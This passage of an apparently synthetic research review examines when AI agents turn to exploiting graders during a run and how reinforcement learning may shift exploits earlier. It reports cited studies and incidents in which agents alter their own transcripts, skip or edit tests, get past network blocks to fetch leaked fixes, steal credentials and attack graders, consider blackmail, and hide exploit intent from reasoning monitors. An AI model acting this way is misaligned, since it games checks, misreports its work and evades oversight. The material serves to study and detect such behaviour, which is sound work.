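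The transcripts are not fully reliable. Agents had altered parts of the record in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. Every alteration the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but a more careful one would have been harder to notice. The agents were trying to change the record of their actions, and a search for attempts to manipulate the written reasoning found none. Statements of intent are therefore probably more reliable than the recorded actions around them. That helps with dating an agent's intentions, but the less reliable record of actions makes it harder to check whether the agent did what it said.

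Something outside the agents' control probably stopped the coordinators' runs on 12 July, and many transcripts break off early. So nobody knows what most of these agents would have submitted, or whether some would have returned to honest work.

### Why one label per run isn't enough

A single label has to leave out part of what happened in runs like these. "Fallback" describes how Claude Opus 4.6 came to look for the BrowseComp answers but not the organised search that followed. "Planned" describes the search but suggests that the model set out to cheat, which it doesn't seem to have done. It would be better to record separately how an agent turned to an exploit and where any later plan came from:

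| Run | Turn to the exploit | Source of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | after hundreds of failed searches | its own |
| PHASEONE10841 | apparently before it was sure the task was impossible | its own at first, then shared |
| PHASEONE[big] | not documented | partly notes from PHASEONE10841 |
| The agent that refused | none | saw the attack and rejected it |

Studies also need separate dates for when an agent turns to an exploit and when the exploit first works. Suppose an agent works honestly for the first 300 steps of a 1,000-step run, turns to an exploit after repeated failures, and gets it to work at step 960. On the normalised scale, the turn comes at 0.30 and the success at 0.96. If a study recorded only the success, the exploit would look like a last resort near the end, even though the agent had spent almost two-thirds of the run on it.

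An agent that has committed to a long plan may try several exploits without making another honest attempt. This is another reason to count only the first exploit in a run when testing whether failure causes exploits.

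## Does training turn a fallback into an opening plan?

Reinforcement learning could plausibly turn a fallback into an opening plan, but the evidence for this is indirect. Published training runs show exploits becoming more common as training goes on, not moving earlier within each run. The two are easy to confuse because researchers use similar words for both. *SimHack* (2026) defines the "onset" of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled runs contain an exploit. A training step is one update to the model after a batch of runs, whereas a step within a run is one action by one agent.

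### How reinforcement could bring an exploit forward

Take version B of the invented example, in which three repairs fail and the agent then skips the tests at step 17. The run gets full marks, and training changes the model's parameters roughly in proportion to

A × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ).

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gave to action aₜ after the history hₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes that action more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better the run scored than comparable runs. The sum covers every step, so the good score makes the three honest repairs more likely, and also makes skipping the tests more likely after three failures. Taken alone, this update teaches the model to try honest repairs first and exploit the grader when they fail, which is the learned switch rule.

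The exploit could still move earlier in two ways. The model uses the same parameters at every step, so an update that makes the exploit more likely at step 17 may also make it somewhat more likely at step 2. The model will also try the exploit early in a few runs by chance, and if those runs score better on average, training will reinforce the early attempts.

The advantage also affects which tasks teach the exploit. In a common training method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and a run with score r has the advantage

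A = (r − mean score) / (standard deviation of scores).

Suppose seven of eight runs on a hard task score 0 and the eighth scores 1 by skipping the tests. That run gets an advantage of about 2.6. If the other seven had solved the task honestly, all eight would have scored 1 and the exploit's advantage would have been 0. Training therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on tasks where honest work usually fails.

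This fits the results of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), where training on easier coding problems slowed the growth of exploits and lowered their final rate. Training for 800 steps instead of 400 made no significant difference, so the easier problems didn't just delay the exploits. But developers have good reasons to avoid easy tasks. The Qwen Team filtered out overly easy examples when training its coding model, to focus on informative failures (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). That choice probably also leaves more reward to gain from exploits.

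### A small example

Suppose a model follows one of three strategies in each run: exploit the grader at once, work honestly and exploit only if stuck, or work honestly throughout. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time, and the exploit always works. When the model gets stuck, it has time left for the exploit in half of cases, so exploiting only if stuck succeeds in 70% of runs (40% + half of 60%).

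At first, the model follows these strategies in 1%, 9% and 90% of runs. After each round, suppose that training simply makes the model imitate its successful runs. Each strategy's share is then multiplied by its success rate, and the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%:

| Training round | Exploit at once | Exploit if stuck | Honest throughout | Fallbacks as a share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
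| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 73% |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 73% | 57% |
| 5 | 29% | 44% | 27% | 31% |
| 8 | 63% | 33% | 4% | 13% |
| 12 | 89% | 11% | under 1% | 4% |

The fallback strategy first becomes more common because it works better than honest work, then becomes less common because exploiting the grader immediately works better than either. Most exploits are fallbacks in round 0 but almost none are by round 12, so a study of only one round would miss the change.

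This result depends on agents running out of time. If a stuck agent always had time for the exploit, the fallback strategy would succeed in every run, just like the immediate exploit. Training would remove the purely honest strategy but would not favour the early exploit over the late one, so fallbacks would stay at 84% of exploits however long training went on. Training favours the early exploit only if the time it saves affects the score, for instance through a step limit or a penalty for long runs. The Qwen Team penalised runs that went past a maximum number of turns, which could make a late exploit score lower than an early one.

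An exploit that requires some honest work first would also stop the shift. If the grader first checks that most of the program runs, an agent that exploits at once scores zero, and training soon removes that strategy. The model would learn to do enough honest work to make the exploit possible, so its exploits would still come late, even if it had intended them from the start.

For a model to learn to use a loophole at step 1, the loophole also has to recur, because the model can't start with one it hasn't found. On new tasks, training might instead leave the model with a habit of looking for loopholes early.

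### Exploits that spread during training

The best-known example comes from the training run in which Baker and colleagues monitored a frontier model's reasoning. The model discovered two exploits. In one, it used a bug to exit its program before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception from code outside the testing framework, which made the framework skip tests. Each exploit spread to nearly all the training environments, and its rate fell quickly once OpenAI's staff patched the bug behind it. The staff noticed the early-exit exploit at about the same time as their monitor detected it, but the monitor detected the test-skipping exploit before they noticed it.

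This is good evidence for the first half of the mechanism, that training makes a successful exploit more common. The second half is only plausible. Both tricks take very little code and seem to need hardly any knowledge of the task, so a model could use them almost from its first step, but Baker and colleagues tracked how often the exploits occurred in training, not where they began within each run.

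In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a weaker model on tasks where it could edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. The rate of exploits rose steadily. By about halfway through training, a monitor that saw only the model's reasoning caught almost all of them, because the model had become more open about what it was doing. The model therefore also stated its intent to exploit the tests more often, but it could have done so before or after an honest attempt.

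Agents may keep looking for exploits after one is blocked. Coding tasks taken from real projects can leak their answers because the project's later history contains the fix. The Qwen Team removed the usual routes to that history before training, but later in training, agents began reconnecting their local copy of a project to GitHub, the site that hosts the original, or downloading the history with other commands. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to the project with a tool for network access, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting runs by hand, the team concluded that this had effectively eliminated the exploits.

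These workarounds appeared late in training, and the team links them to the model's growing ability. They take several actions, but an agent doesn't have to try and fail to fix the bug first, so it could start on them immediately. The team doesn't report whether the agent did so.

The model in *SWE-Master* (2026) also tried to retrieve fixes from project histories, but the environment blocked it throughout training. When the researchers later removed the block, the model's performance fell slightly. They suggest that it had never learned to use the exploit well, so its attempts succeeded less often than honest work would have. The drop was small and other explanations are possible, but the result fits the idea that an exploit needs reinforcement before it can replace honest work.

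Some leaked answers also need more work after the agent copies them. In one run from *Maco-RL* (2026), the model copied missing code from a parallel folder, then had to fix the errors this code caused when other files loaded it. Training could still move this kind of exploit to the start of a run, because the extra work comes after the copying. The researchers removed the leaked copies and the revealing history from the environments, so the agent can't use them at any stage of a run.

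### When training fails to produce exploits

Reinforcement can strengthen an exploit only if the model has tried it. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes training Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group tried many variations, including one that gave the model feedback on its first attempt. The models learned to exploit the grader very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Some apparent exploits were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the weak grader missed.

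The feedback version is the most relevant to fallbacks because a model that had just failed had an obvious reason to try something else, yet it still rarely learned to exploit the grader. However, these results come from only one family of fairly small models. EleutherAI also trained models directly on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. Without a prompt to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. Models may therefore differ in how readily they carry an exploit from one problem to the next, which they would seem to need to do to open with an exploit on an unfamiliar task.

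The starting rate doesn't reliably predict how quickly exploits spread either. *SimHack* found that a model that exploits more before training doesn't necessarily reach the halfway point sooner, since a model that rarely uses an exploit at first may discover and amplify it quickly. In the small example, raising the starting share of immediate exploits would always bring the takeover forward, but in real training the timing also depends on the tasks, the grader and the training settings.

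### Comparing models before and after training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models in eight settings, such as a sales job where the model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning. The second model had a higher exploit rate in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

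The later models also mentioned relevant features of the task more often, for example that they could score well on a data-entry job without knowing what one of its entries asked for. This may not show a move towards planning, because, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out, the earlier models may have reasoned in the same way without writing it down. Some of the earlier models also struggled to get far enough in complicated settings to exploit anything.

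Even a clean comparison of two models would show only the start and end of training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether exploit rates rise smoothly or jump at certain points. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but the two models' training differed entirely after a shared initial stage. It also measures only whether a run contains an exploit, not when the exploit occurs.

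An Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of rewarding exploits. The researchers trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew to be vulnerable, all of the kind Anthropic uses to train its production models. They compared the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, with the checkpoint, or saved copy, from which its training began.

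Qi and colleagues then put both models in simulations of recent security incidents. The original checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised attack. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, moved between machines, tried to fetch the answer key and attempted to take over the grader. In another simulation, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real, then attacked.

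In these cases, Hacker-Opus's reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The model seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving couldn't earn a high score. Training on exploits had evidently made it more willing to carry out long plans, and a stated wish for a high score could easily lead to an opening plan. But the published summary doesn't show when in a run these statements appeared, so Hacker-Opus may have written some of them only after meeting an obstacle. OpenAI similarly reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, but this also doesn't show when in a run the idea of an exploit comes up.

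### What "before" means in the PRIME study

An agent that plans from the start to exploit a grader needs some idea of how graders fail. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tracks how a model acquires this understanding, which the paper calls PRIME. The main experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems, using a grader with three known flaws. A stricter set of tests, not used in the reward, checked whether each program worked.

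The researchers measured PRIME in three ways. Judge models read the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems. At each checkpoint, the researchers also gave the model a fixed set of submitted programs and asked it three questions about each one:

- Does the program solve the task?
- Would a limited grader accept it?
- Is there a way it could pass the grader despite failing the task?

Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers then looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that matched high scores.

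The combined score, Φ, is the share of known exploits for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. The researchers counted sustained exploitation as beginning when at least 25% of the model's own programs passed the flawed grader but failed the strict tests at two checkpoints in a row. The order during training was as follows:

| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| Model can judge whether a program is correct | 27 |
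| Model can predict what the grader accepts | 47 |
| Model can explain how an exploit works | 103 |
| Combined score Φ passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Sustained exploitation begins | 164 |

These are all points in training. Within a run, the model reads a problem, reasons, and submits one program, so it can't fail first and then fall back on an exploit. The study therefore can't show whether the model thinks of exploits earlier in a long run as training goes on.

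The model came to understand exploits before it used them often, but after it had first used one. In a published example, it was already submitting an object that compares as equal to any answer at step 40, and its explanations of exploits did not pass the threshold until step 103. The questions also give the model a strong hint, since they mention a limited grader and ask how a bad program might pass it. A high score therefore shows that the model can explain an exploit when asked, but not that it would think of one unprompted.

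Still, the measure provides information that the current exploit rate doesn't. Checkpoints with an exploit rate below 5% but a high Φ averaged 37% twenty training steps later, while those with a current rate of 15–30% but a low Φ reached only 25%. When the researchers suppressed the related internal patterns, the exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, so PRIME seems to contribute to the exploits. However, ordinary failures also increased.

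The model's understanding also persisted after it had mostly stopped exploiting the grader. At about step 180, the researchers began rewarding a copy of the model on the strict tests instead. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but Φ hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed grader, and the copy returned to a 25% exploit rate in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training. If agents behave similarly, a model could still begin a new task with a good idea of how to find an exploit, even after its developers have patched every known one.

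What the model wrote about exploits also changed. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of exploit programs as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged in 74% of cases that the program failed the task. A search for open admissions would therefore find more of them at later checkpoints, even if the model thought of the exploit at the same point in every run.

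### The missing comparison across checkpoints

No study found so far has tracked how early in a run the first exploit, or the first statement of intent to exploit, appears across training checkpoints. The shift from fallback to opening plan is therefore still a prediction. The closest comparison may be METR's fine-tuning task, where o1-preview tried honest work first and the later o3 usually proposed an exploit in the first text it wrote. But the o1-preview evidence comes from a single run, and the two models differ in many ways besides the amount of training.

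The public runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, where the median first attempt came at 0.60, don't refute the prediction. Those agents faced particular task files, often had to find the loopholes first, and may have had little practice with the same flaws in training.

To test the prediction, researchers could save checkpoints throughout a training run with a recurring loophole and have each one attempt the same set of tasks many times. They should record both the turn at which each exploit occurs and how far through the attempt that is, as a fraction, because the length of attempts can change during training. With the Qwen Team's block in place, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns, so the fraction for an exploit at turn 30 would fall from 0.60 to 0.23.

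A later checkpoint may also find loopholes faster because it is more capable. Telling every checkpoint about the loophole at the start would remove most of that advantage. The researchers would also need a second model, trained from the same starting point for the same number of steps but with the loophole closed. If the first statement of intent moved towards the start only in the model rewarded for the exploit, the cause would be that reward rather than training in general.

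## Is the stated reason what drove the exploit?

The stated reason sometimes does drive the exploit, but models also act on things they never write down, and some of the reasons they give have little effect on what they do. This matters for working out when a model decided to exploit the grader, because researchers usually date an intention from the sentence that states it.

A reasoning trace is faithful if the reasons in it are what caused the behaviour. To test this, researchers have to intervene, for example by rerunning the model from a chosen point, cutting its reasoning short, altering its internal activity, or changing what training rewards it for writing. Most of these experiments use short tasks, and some don't involve grader exploits, so applying their results to long agent runs requires some caution.

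### Rerunning a model from a chosen point

A model picks its words partly at random, so the same history can lead to different endings. In resampling, a researcher reruns the model many times from just after a sentence and many times from just before it, then compares how often each set of reruns ends in an exploit. In version A of the invented example, the agent wrote at step 2 that only the score mattered. Suppose that 60 of 100 reruns that keep this sentence end in an exploit, and so do 57 of 100 that start just before it. The sentence would have made little difference to how often the agent exploited the grader, even though it correctly indicated what the agent went on to do.

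After a thought is removed from a model's reasoning, the model may write it again a few lines later, which hides the effect of removing it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoided this by resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They used a blackmail test in which a model learns of an executive's affair and can threaten to reveal it to protect itself. For each of four models, they took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and did 100 reruns per sentence.

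Removing sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, barely changed the distribution of outcomes. The change, measured by KL divergence, was 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. These sentences were also the easiest to remove. Sentences in which the model formed a plan had a larger effect.

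In this test, the plan mattered more than the motive the model gave for it. If exploits work the same way, "I will skip the tests" is a better guide to when an exploit became likely than "three attempts have not worked". Whether they do is very uncertain, since blackmail and skipping unit tests have little in common. Still, the result is a good reason to record separately when the model proposes the exploit and when it gives its excuse.

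Macar and colleagues also tried adding sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had effects close to zero, but sentences the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. So if a researcher inserts a handwritten thought and nothing changes, the thought may still matter when the model generates it unprompted.

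### o3 and the unreadable engine code

Gerson and Aditya used resampling to study exploits by closed models, whose developers show only summaries of the reasoning. They couldn't restart a model partway through its reasoning, so they reran it from before and after each action, counting the reasoning that led to an action as part of that action.

The main task was tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a strong program. The agent gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. It could exchange a set number of points for hints, or it could cheat, for example by editing the board file or running the hint program without giving up points. Its instructions were to read the game's code first, so it could have seen the loopholes early. It then played a practice game before the official one.

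Let m be the share of runs in which the agent bought a hint, out of all runs in which it either bought a hint or cheated. A lower m means more cheating. The effect of action Aᵢ, given the prompt x and the earlier actions, is

E[m | x, A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | x, A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁].

Gerson and Aditya estimated each term from 20 reruns.

After reading the game's code, o3 often tried to read the source code of the opponent's engine too, and runs where it did ended in cheating more often. To check whether the attempt itself mattered, Gerson and Aditya resampled four runs. In the two that ended in cheating, the attempt to read the engine was the most influential action. In the two that ended with a hint, the most influential actions were the ones where o3 went straight to the practice game. In one of these runs, m rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 over three such actions.

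o3 seems more likely to have become inclined to cheat while trying to read the engine, or in the reasoning just before, than to have been following an earlier plan. If it had already settled on cheating, reruns from just before the attempt would have cheated about as often as reruns from just after it, and the attempt would have shown almost no effect. The runs had also been nearly identical up to that point. The attempt gave o3 no obvious new opportunity to cheat, because Gerson and Aditya had compiled the engine's code, so o3 got only an error message and learned nothing new about the game.

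A published summary of o3's reasoning at this point fits that reading. o3 wrote that, to maximise its score, it would ideally avoid hints, and that it could inspect the opponent's code and copy its method of choosing moves. This is an early strategy for scoring well, but not yet a proposal to cheat in the official game. Resampling whole actions can't show which of the thought about the score, the attempt to read the code or the error message made the difference. Gerson and Aditya make no claim about o3's motives and leave open whether the fork is random.

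The fork came before the practice game, so o3 had not yet lost a game. In these runs the chance of an exploit changed early, before any failure or clear statement of intent. An annotator who looked for the first sentence proposing to cheat would probably date the change too late.

With only 20 reruns on each side, the difference between two shares near one-half has a margin of error of about 0.31, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 is borderline by itself. Picking the most influential of several actions also tends to exaggerate its effect. The agreement among the four runs is more convincing than any one of them, and Gerson and Aditya call the evidence moderate.

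They found no such fork in GPT-5. In one run, GPT-5 ran the hint program directly to avoid paying. This action got a very high score, but none of 20 reruns repeated it, so the score reflected one unusual sample. In another run, GPT-5 played the official game honestly until it was losing, then deleted the game's files to try to restart. Of 20 reruns started shortly before the deletion, only one ended in cheating. This suggests that cheating was still unlikely late in the run, which is rare evidence for a fallback that doesn't depend on what the model wrote. However, one in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%.

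Gerson and Aditya also restarted GPT-5 200 times from a single point, just after it had lost the practice game. It cheated in 43 of these reruns. Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one, but most of the reruns didn't end in cheating, even though they all followed the same loss. Someone who saw only one of the 43 might conclude that the loss was enough to make GPT-5 cheat.

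In one of the 43, GPT-5 considered running the hint program for free but decided it was best to "follow the ethical rules and play fairly". It planned to buy one hint if it started losing, but it ended up cheating. A coder should therefore not treat an initial statement of honest intent as evidence that the model had ruled out the exploit for good.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Resampling shows when the chance of an exploit changes, while truncation measures how early the model could give an answer that passes. Truncation can therefore expose an exploit that the model never mentions. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduced a truncation method called *TRACE* in October 2025. It keeps the first 10% of a model's reasoning, forces the model to answer, and checks whether the answer passes the grader, then repeats this with the first 20%, and so on. The idea is that using a loophole takes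 less work than solving the problem, so a model that exploits one can pass with very little reasoning.

In one setup, the researchers trained small models on maths problems and disguised the correct answer as the problem's number. One problem asks how many carrots a horse can earn by moving around a chessboard. The answer is 0, and the problem was labelled "0". At each cut, the researchers sampled five answers from a model trained with this loophole and five from one trained without it:

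| Reasoning kept | Honest model's answers | Exploiting model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31, 64, 32, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 20% | 13, 30, 2, 31, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 80% | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The exploiting model's written reasoning never mentioned the label. It calculated a net gain of 2 carrots, then justified changing the answer to 0. When the researchers cut the reasoning off just after it reached 2, the model still answered 0 every time, so the answer didn't depend on the written calculation.

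The TRACE score is the area under the curve of pass rate against the share of reasoning kept. A response that passes wherever the reasoning is cut off scores 1, and one that passes only when at least half the reasoning is kept scores 0.5. A response counts as an exploit if it scores higher than the model's average before training.

A separate test confirmed that the label was an unstated cause of the answers. One exploiting model got 75.2% of problems right when the label was the correct answer, 19.6% when there was no label, and 1.3% when the label was wrong. A comparison model trained without the loophole stayed at 27% to 28% in all three conditions.

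A much larger model that read the reasoning had lower F1 scores than TRACE at spotting these exploits. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed exploits and false alarms. On the disguised-answer maths problems, TRACE scored between 0.88 and 0.96 for the four models tested, and the larger model scored between 0.52 and 0.76. The gap was wider on coding problems with a solution in the prompt, where TRACE scored between 0.59 and 0.65 and the larger model scored between 0.05 and 0.16.

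The reader did much better when using the loophole required calculation. In another version, the prompt either gave the answer openly or replaced it with a sum that the model had to calculate. The reader caught 65% of exploits when the answer appeared directly, 90% when it took one step to work out and 96% when it took three. Exploits that need reasoning tend to leave a trace in the text, so the model is most likely to leave an exploit unmentioned when it is simple.

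TRACE is less useful for telling when a model decided to exploit. The loophole stays in the prompt at every cut, so an early pass shows that the model would use it if it had to answer at once, not that it had already decided to. Suppose the invented agent were told to submit at step 5, before it had written any of its function. If it had planned the exploit from the start, it would skip the tests. But it might also skip them if it exploits only when stuck, because the order to submit leaves it no chance to work honestly.

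Macar and colleagues ran a related experiment that avoids this problem. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, so any remaining bias towards the hinted answer had to come from those sentences. Across 40 questions, this bias usually grew gradually as they copied more sentences. The model also used "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30% less often when given the hint.

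An unstated influence of this kind can't be traced to a single moment. It biases many small choices in the same direction, so the conclusion is largely settled by the time the model states it. Agents may become ready to exploit graders in the same gradual way, though nobody has tested this on long runs.

TRACE was also tested only on loopholes the researchers had planted and on models with at most 14 billion parameters. It works badly when a model can guess the answer or produce it without written reasoning, because an honest response then passes early too. If the model already exploited some problems before training, its starting score is too high to serve as a fair baseline.

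### Reading a decision before the model writes it

Researchers can also look for a decision in the model's internal activity. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from that activity, such as the model's next action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would use a tool. In some cases, the probes predicted this correctly before the model had written any reasoning.

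They then pushed the model's activity towards the opposite decision, a technique called steering. This flipped the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When it did, the model often justified the new choice in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. The researchers knew that steering had changed the decision, but the model gave a plausible, unrelated reason. Using a tool is not an exploit, but the result shows that a model can produce a situational rationalisation.

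*Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, probed models that could act or abstain at four points in their reasoning, and found that the decision formed late. The paper also warns against probing after the reasoning has finished, because the probe may pick up the explanation the model has just written. Whether models decide before they reason probably depends on the setting.

An early signal may also reflect an upcoming mention of an exploit rather than a decision to use it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined probes at points just before a model mentioned a possible answer. In two model families, the probes predicted that mention far better than they predicted the model's final answer, although with another model and task they predicted the final answer better. If a probe detects "skip the tests" at step 4, the agent might therefore only be about to mention skipping them,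 perhaps to reject the idea.

Probes have also found signals specific to exploits. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the coding study described earlier, found that probes could detect the model's understanding of the flawed grader before it answered, and that the signal didn't just duplicate its written reasoning. Suppressing the signal reduced exploits more than suppressing random patterns did, which strengthens the earlier evidence that this understanding contributes to them. The signal still doesn't show when the model decided to exploit the grader, since a model can understand a loophole without intending to use it.

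### The "desperate" pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for a possible internal cause of fallback exploits. The Anthropic team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity on the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a pattern for "desperate" that they could measure, strengthen or weaken in other settings. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

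They then followed this pattern through a coding task with an unreasonable time limit. The model had to add up lists of numbers, and one test allowed 0.0001 seconds for a list of 100,000. Python's built-in function took about five times as long. The numbers in every test list happened to rise in regular steps, so a short formula gave the right totals. The model ended up writing a function that checked a few numbers in the list and, if they followed regular steps, applied the formula. It passed the tests but could give wrong totals for other lists.

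The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt. It grew stronger after each failure, rose most sharply when the model began considering the workaround, and weakened once the tests passed. This is consistent with failures pushing the model towards the exploit. But it is one run, and the pattern doesn't respond only to failure. In a separate coding session, it became active when the model noticed it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do.

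To test for a causal effect, the team steered the model on seven impossible coding tasks. They measured the strength of each push as a fraction of the usual size of the model's internal activity, and the rates below are approximate:

| Pattern | Exploit rate when weakened by 0.1 | Exploit rate when strengthened by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 5% | 70% |
| "Calm" | 65% | 10% |

On the list task, the unsteered model used the exploit in 30% of runs. Strengthening "desperate" by 0.05 raised the rate to 100%, and weakening it by the same amount cut the rate to 0%.

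The written reasoning often showed no sign of the change. In one run with "desperate" strengthened, the model met the same failure, looked at the test inputs and explained the formula in an even tone. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes such reasoning as "composed and methodical". The model accurately stated what it was going to do but left out what had made the exploit more likely. Weakening "calm" also raised the exploit rate, but it left obvious signs, including capital letters and the model asking whether it was "supposed to CHEAT".

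So a calm tone is not evidence that the agent planned the exploit in advance. A coder who reads a calm explanation at step 16 that doesn't mention the earlier failures might class the exploit as opportunistic even though those failures contributed to it. Angry or frantic wording is no more reliable as a sign that failure caused the exploit, since steering can produce it without any extra failures.

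It is harder to tell whether the pattern causes exploits in ordinary runs. In steering experiments, researchers choose how much to change the pattern. If it normally rises by much less than that, its usual effect could be small. The most persuasive result is the fall from 30% to 0% on the list task when the pattern was weakened, which suggests that its ordinary level contributed to the exploits. However, weakening a pattern artificially can also disturb other processes that share the same activity.

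The "desperate" label could also be misleading. A pattern drawn from stories about desperate people may include urgency, a sense that the task is nearly impossible, or pressure to reach a goal, any of which could be raising the exploit rate. But the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model, since "calm" and "desperate" had opposite effects. In a separate blackmail test, strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. The *Breaking Bad* result on suppressing a pattern for a task going badly also supports this.

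The main difficulty for timing is telling whether the pattern or the idea of the workaround came first. Sofroniew and colleagues report that these patterns track the emotion most relevant to the text the model is about to write. The sharp rise when the model considered the workaround could therefore be a result of considering it. The steering results compare whole runs, so they don't show whether the pattern mattered before the idea appeared, after it, or only at the final choice. Researchers could find out by weakening the pattern for a few steps at a time, for instance only between the second failure and the first mention of an exploit.

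### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Dating a model's plan to exploit a grader by when it states its intent assumes that the model was free to state it. Baker and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't. In their experiment with editable tests, described earlier, the model wrote about its exploits so openly that a monitor reading only its reasoning caught almost all of them.

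In a second version, the model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. With this change, the model solved more tasks honestly and exploited the tests less often. But it still exploited them at a substantial rate, and the share of exploits the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

In one published example of such a run, the model considers several ways to fix the problem, makes a note to check certain functions, and then changes a test so that it passes trivially. Nothing in the reasoning leads up to the edit, so a coder would find no statement of intent and might well take the exploit for a last-minute decision.

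The model may have learned to hide its plans, but the results also fit a simpler explanation, that training favoured quick exploits the model could carry out without planning them in words. Baker and colleagues point out that more complex exploits may still need written reasoning. The text looks the same whether the model hid an early intention or never had one, so we can't tell from the lack of a written plan when the model decided to use the exploit, or whether it made a separate decision at all.

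The penalty could also change which statements remain. Suppose 100 exploits consist of 50 opening plans and 50 fallbacks, and the model initially states its intent in all of them. Training then removes 90% of the opening statements, because a plan to beat the grader is easy to flag, but only 40% of the fallback statements, because they look more like ordinary frustration with a bug. That leaves 5 stated opening plans and 30 stated fallbacks, so fallbacks appear to make up 86% of exploits when they make up half.

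These percentages are invented, and Baker and colleagues did not measure whether early statements disappear faster than late ones. But they plausibly could, and someone reading the finished model's traces couldn't tell, so fallbacks would seem to dominate even if the behaviour hadn't changed.

Developers may also put pressure on a model's reasoning unintentionally. Baker and colleagues say this could happen, for example, if developers train a model to make its reasoning presentable to users, or penalise long reasoning to save money. They also worry about their own practice of fixing the loopholes that the monitor found, since this leaves in place the ones that models exploit silently, though they had no evidence that it had caused a problem. Still, anyone comparing the timing of statements in two models needs to know how each developer treated the reasoning during training.

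### What each method can date

| Method | What it can date | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | the action or sentence after which an exploit becomes more likely | which part of the action mattered, and why |
| Truncation | how early the model would exploit if forced to answer | whether it would have done so if left alone |
| Probes | when a related signal appears inside the model | whether the signal is a decision |
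| Steering | nothing within a run, unless researchers apply it to only part of the run | how much the pattern matters at its normal strength |

The penalty experiment doesn't date anything within a run, but it shows how little can be inferred from a missing statement.

Claims about early intent are easier to support than claims about late intent. If a model proposes an exploit in its first text, as o3 usually did on METR's fine-tuning task, no failed attempt on that task can have prompted the idea. Stating the plan may still have had little effect on whether o3 used the exploit, since it seems to have done so whether or not it opened with a plan.

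A first mention of the exploit at step 16 shows that the model had the idea by then, but gives little evidence about whether it already had the idea at step 2. A claim that the exploit was a fallback therefore needs evidence beyond what the model wrote. Claude Opus 4.6's hundreds of failed searches on BrowseComp provide some, though they don't prove that failure caused the change of approach. Reruns of GPT-5's losing game from shortly before the exploit provide a different kind of evidence, since they seldom ended in an exploit.

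If coders count only commitments and not passing mentions, they are more likely to underestimate than overestimate the share of exploits that were planned at the start. A model can easily fail to write down an early intention, but it can't write at step 2 about an exploit it first thinks of at step 16.

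## What does the order show about a persistent objective?

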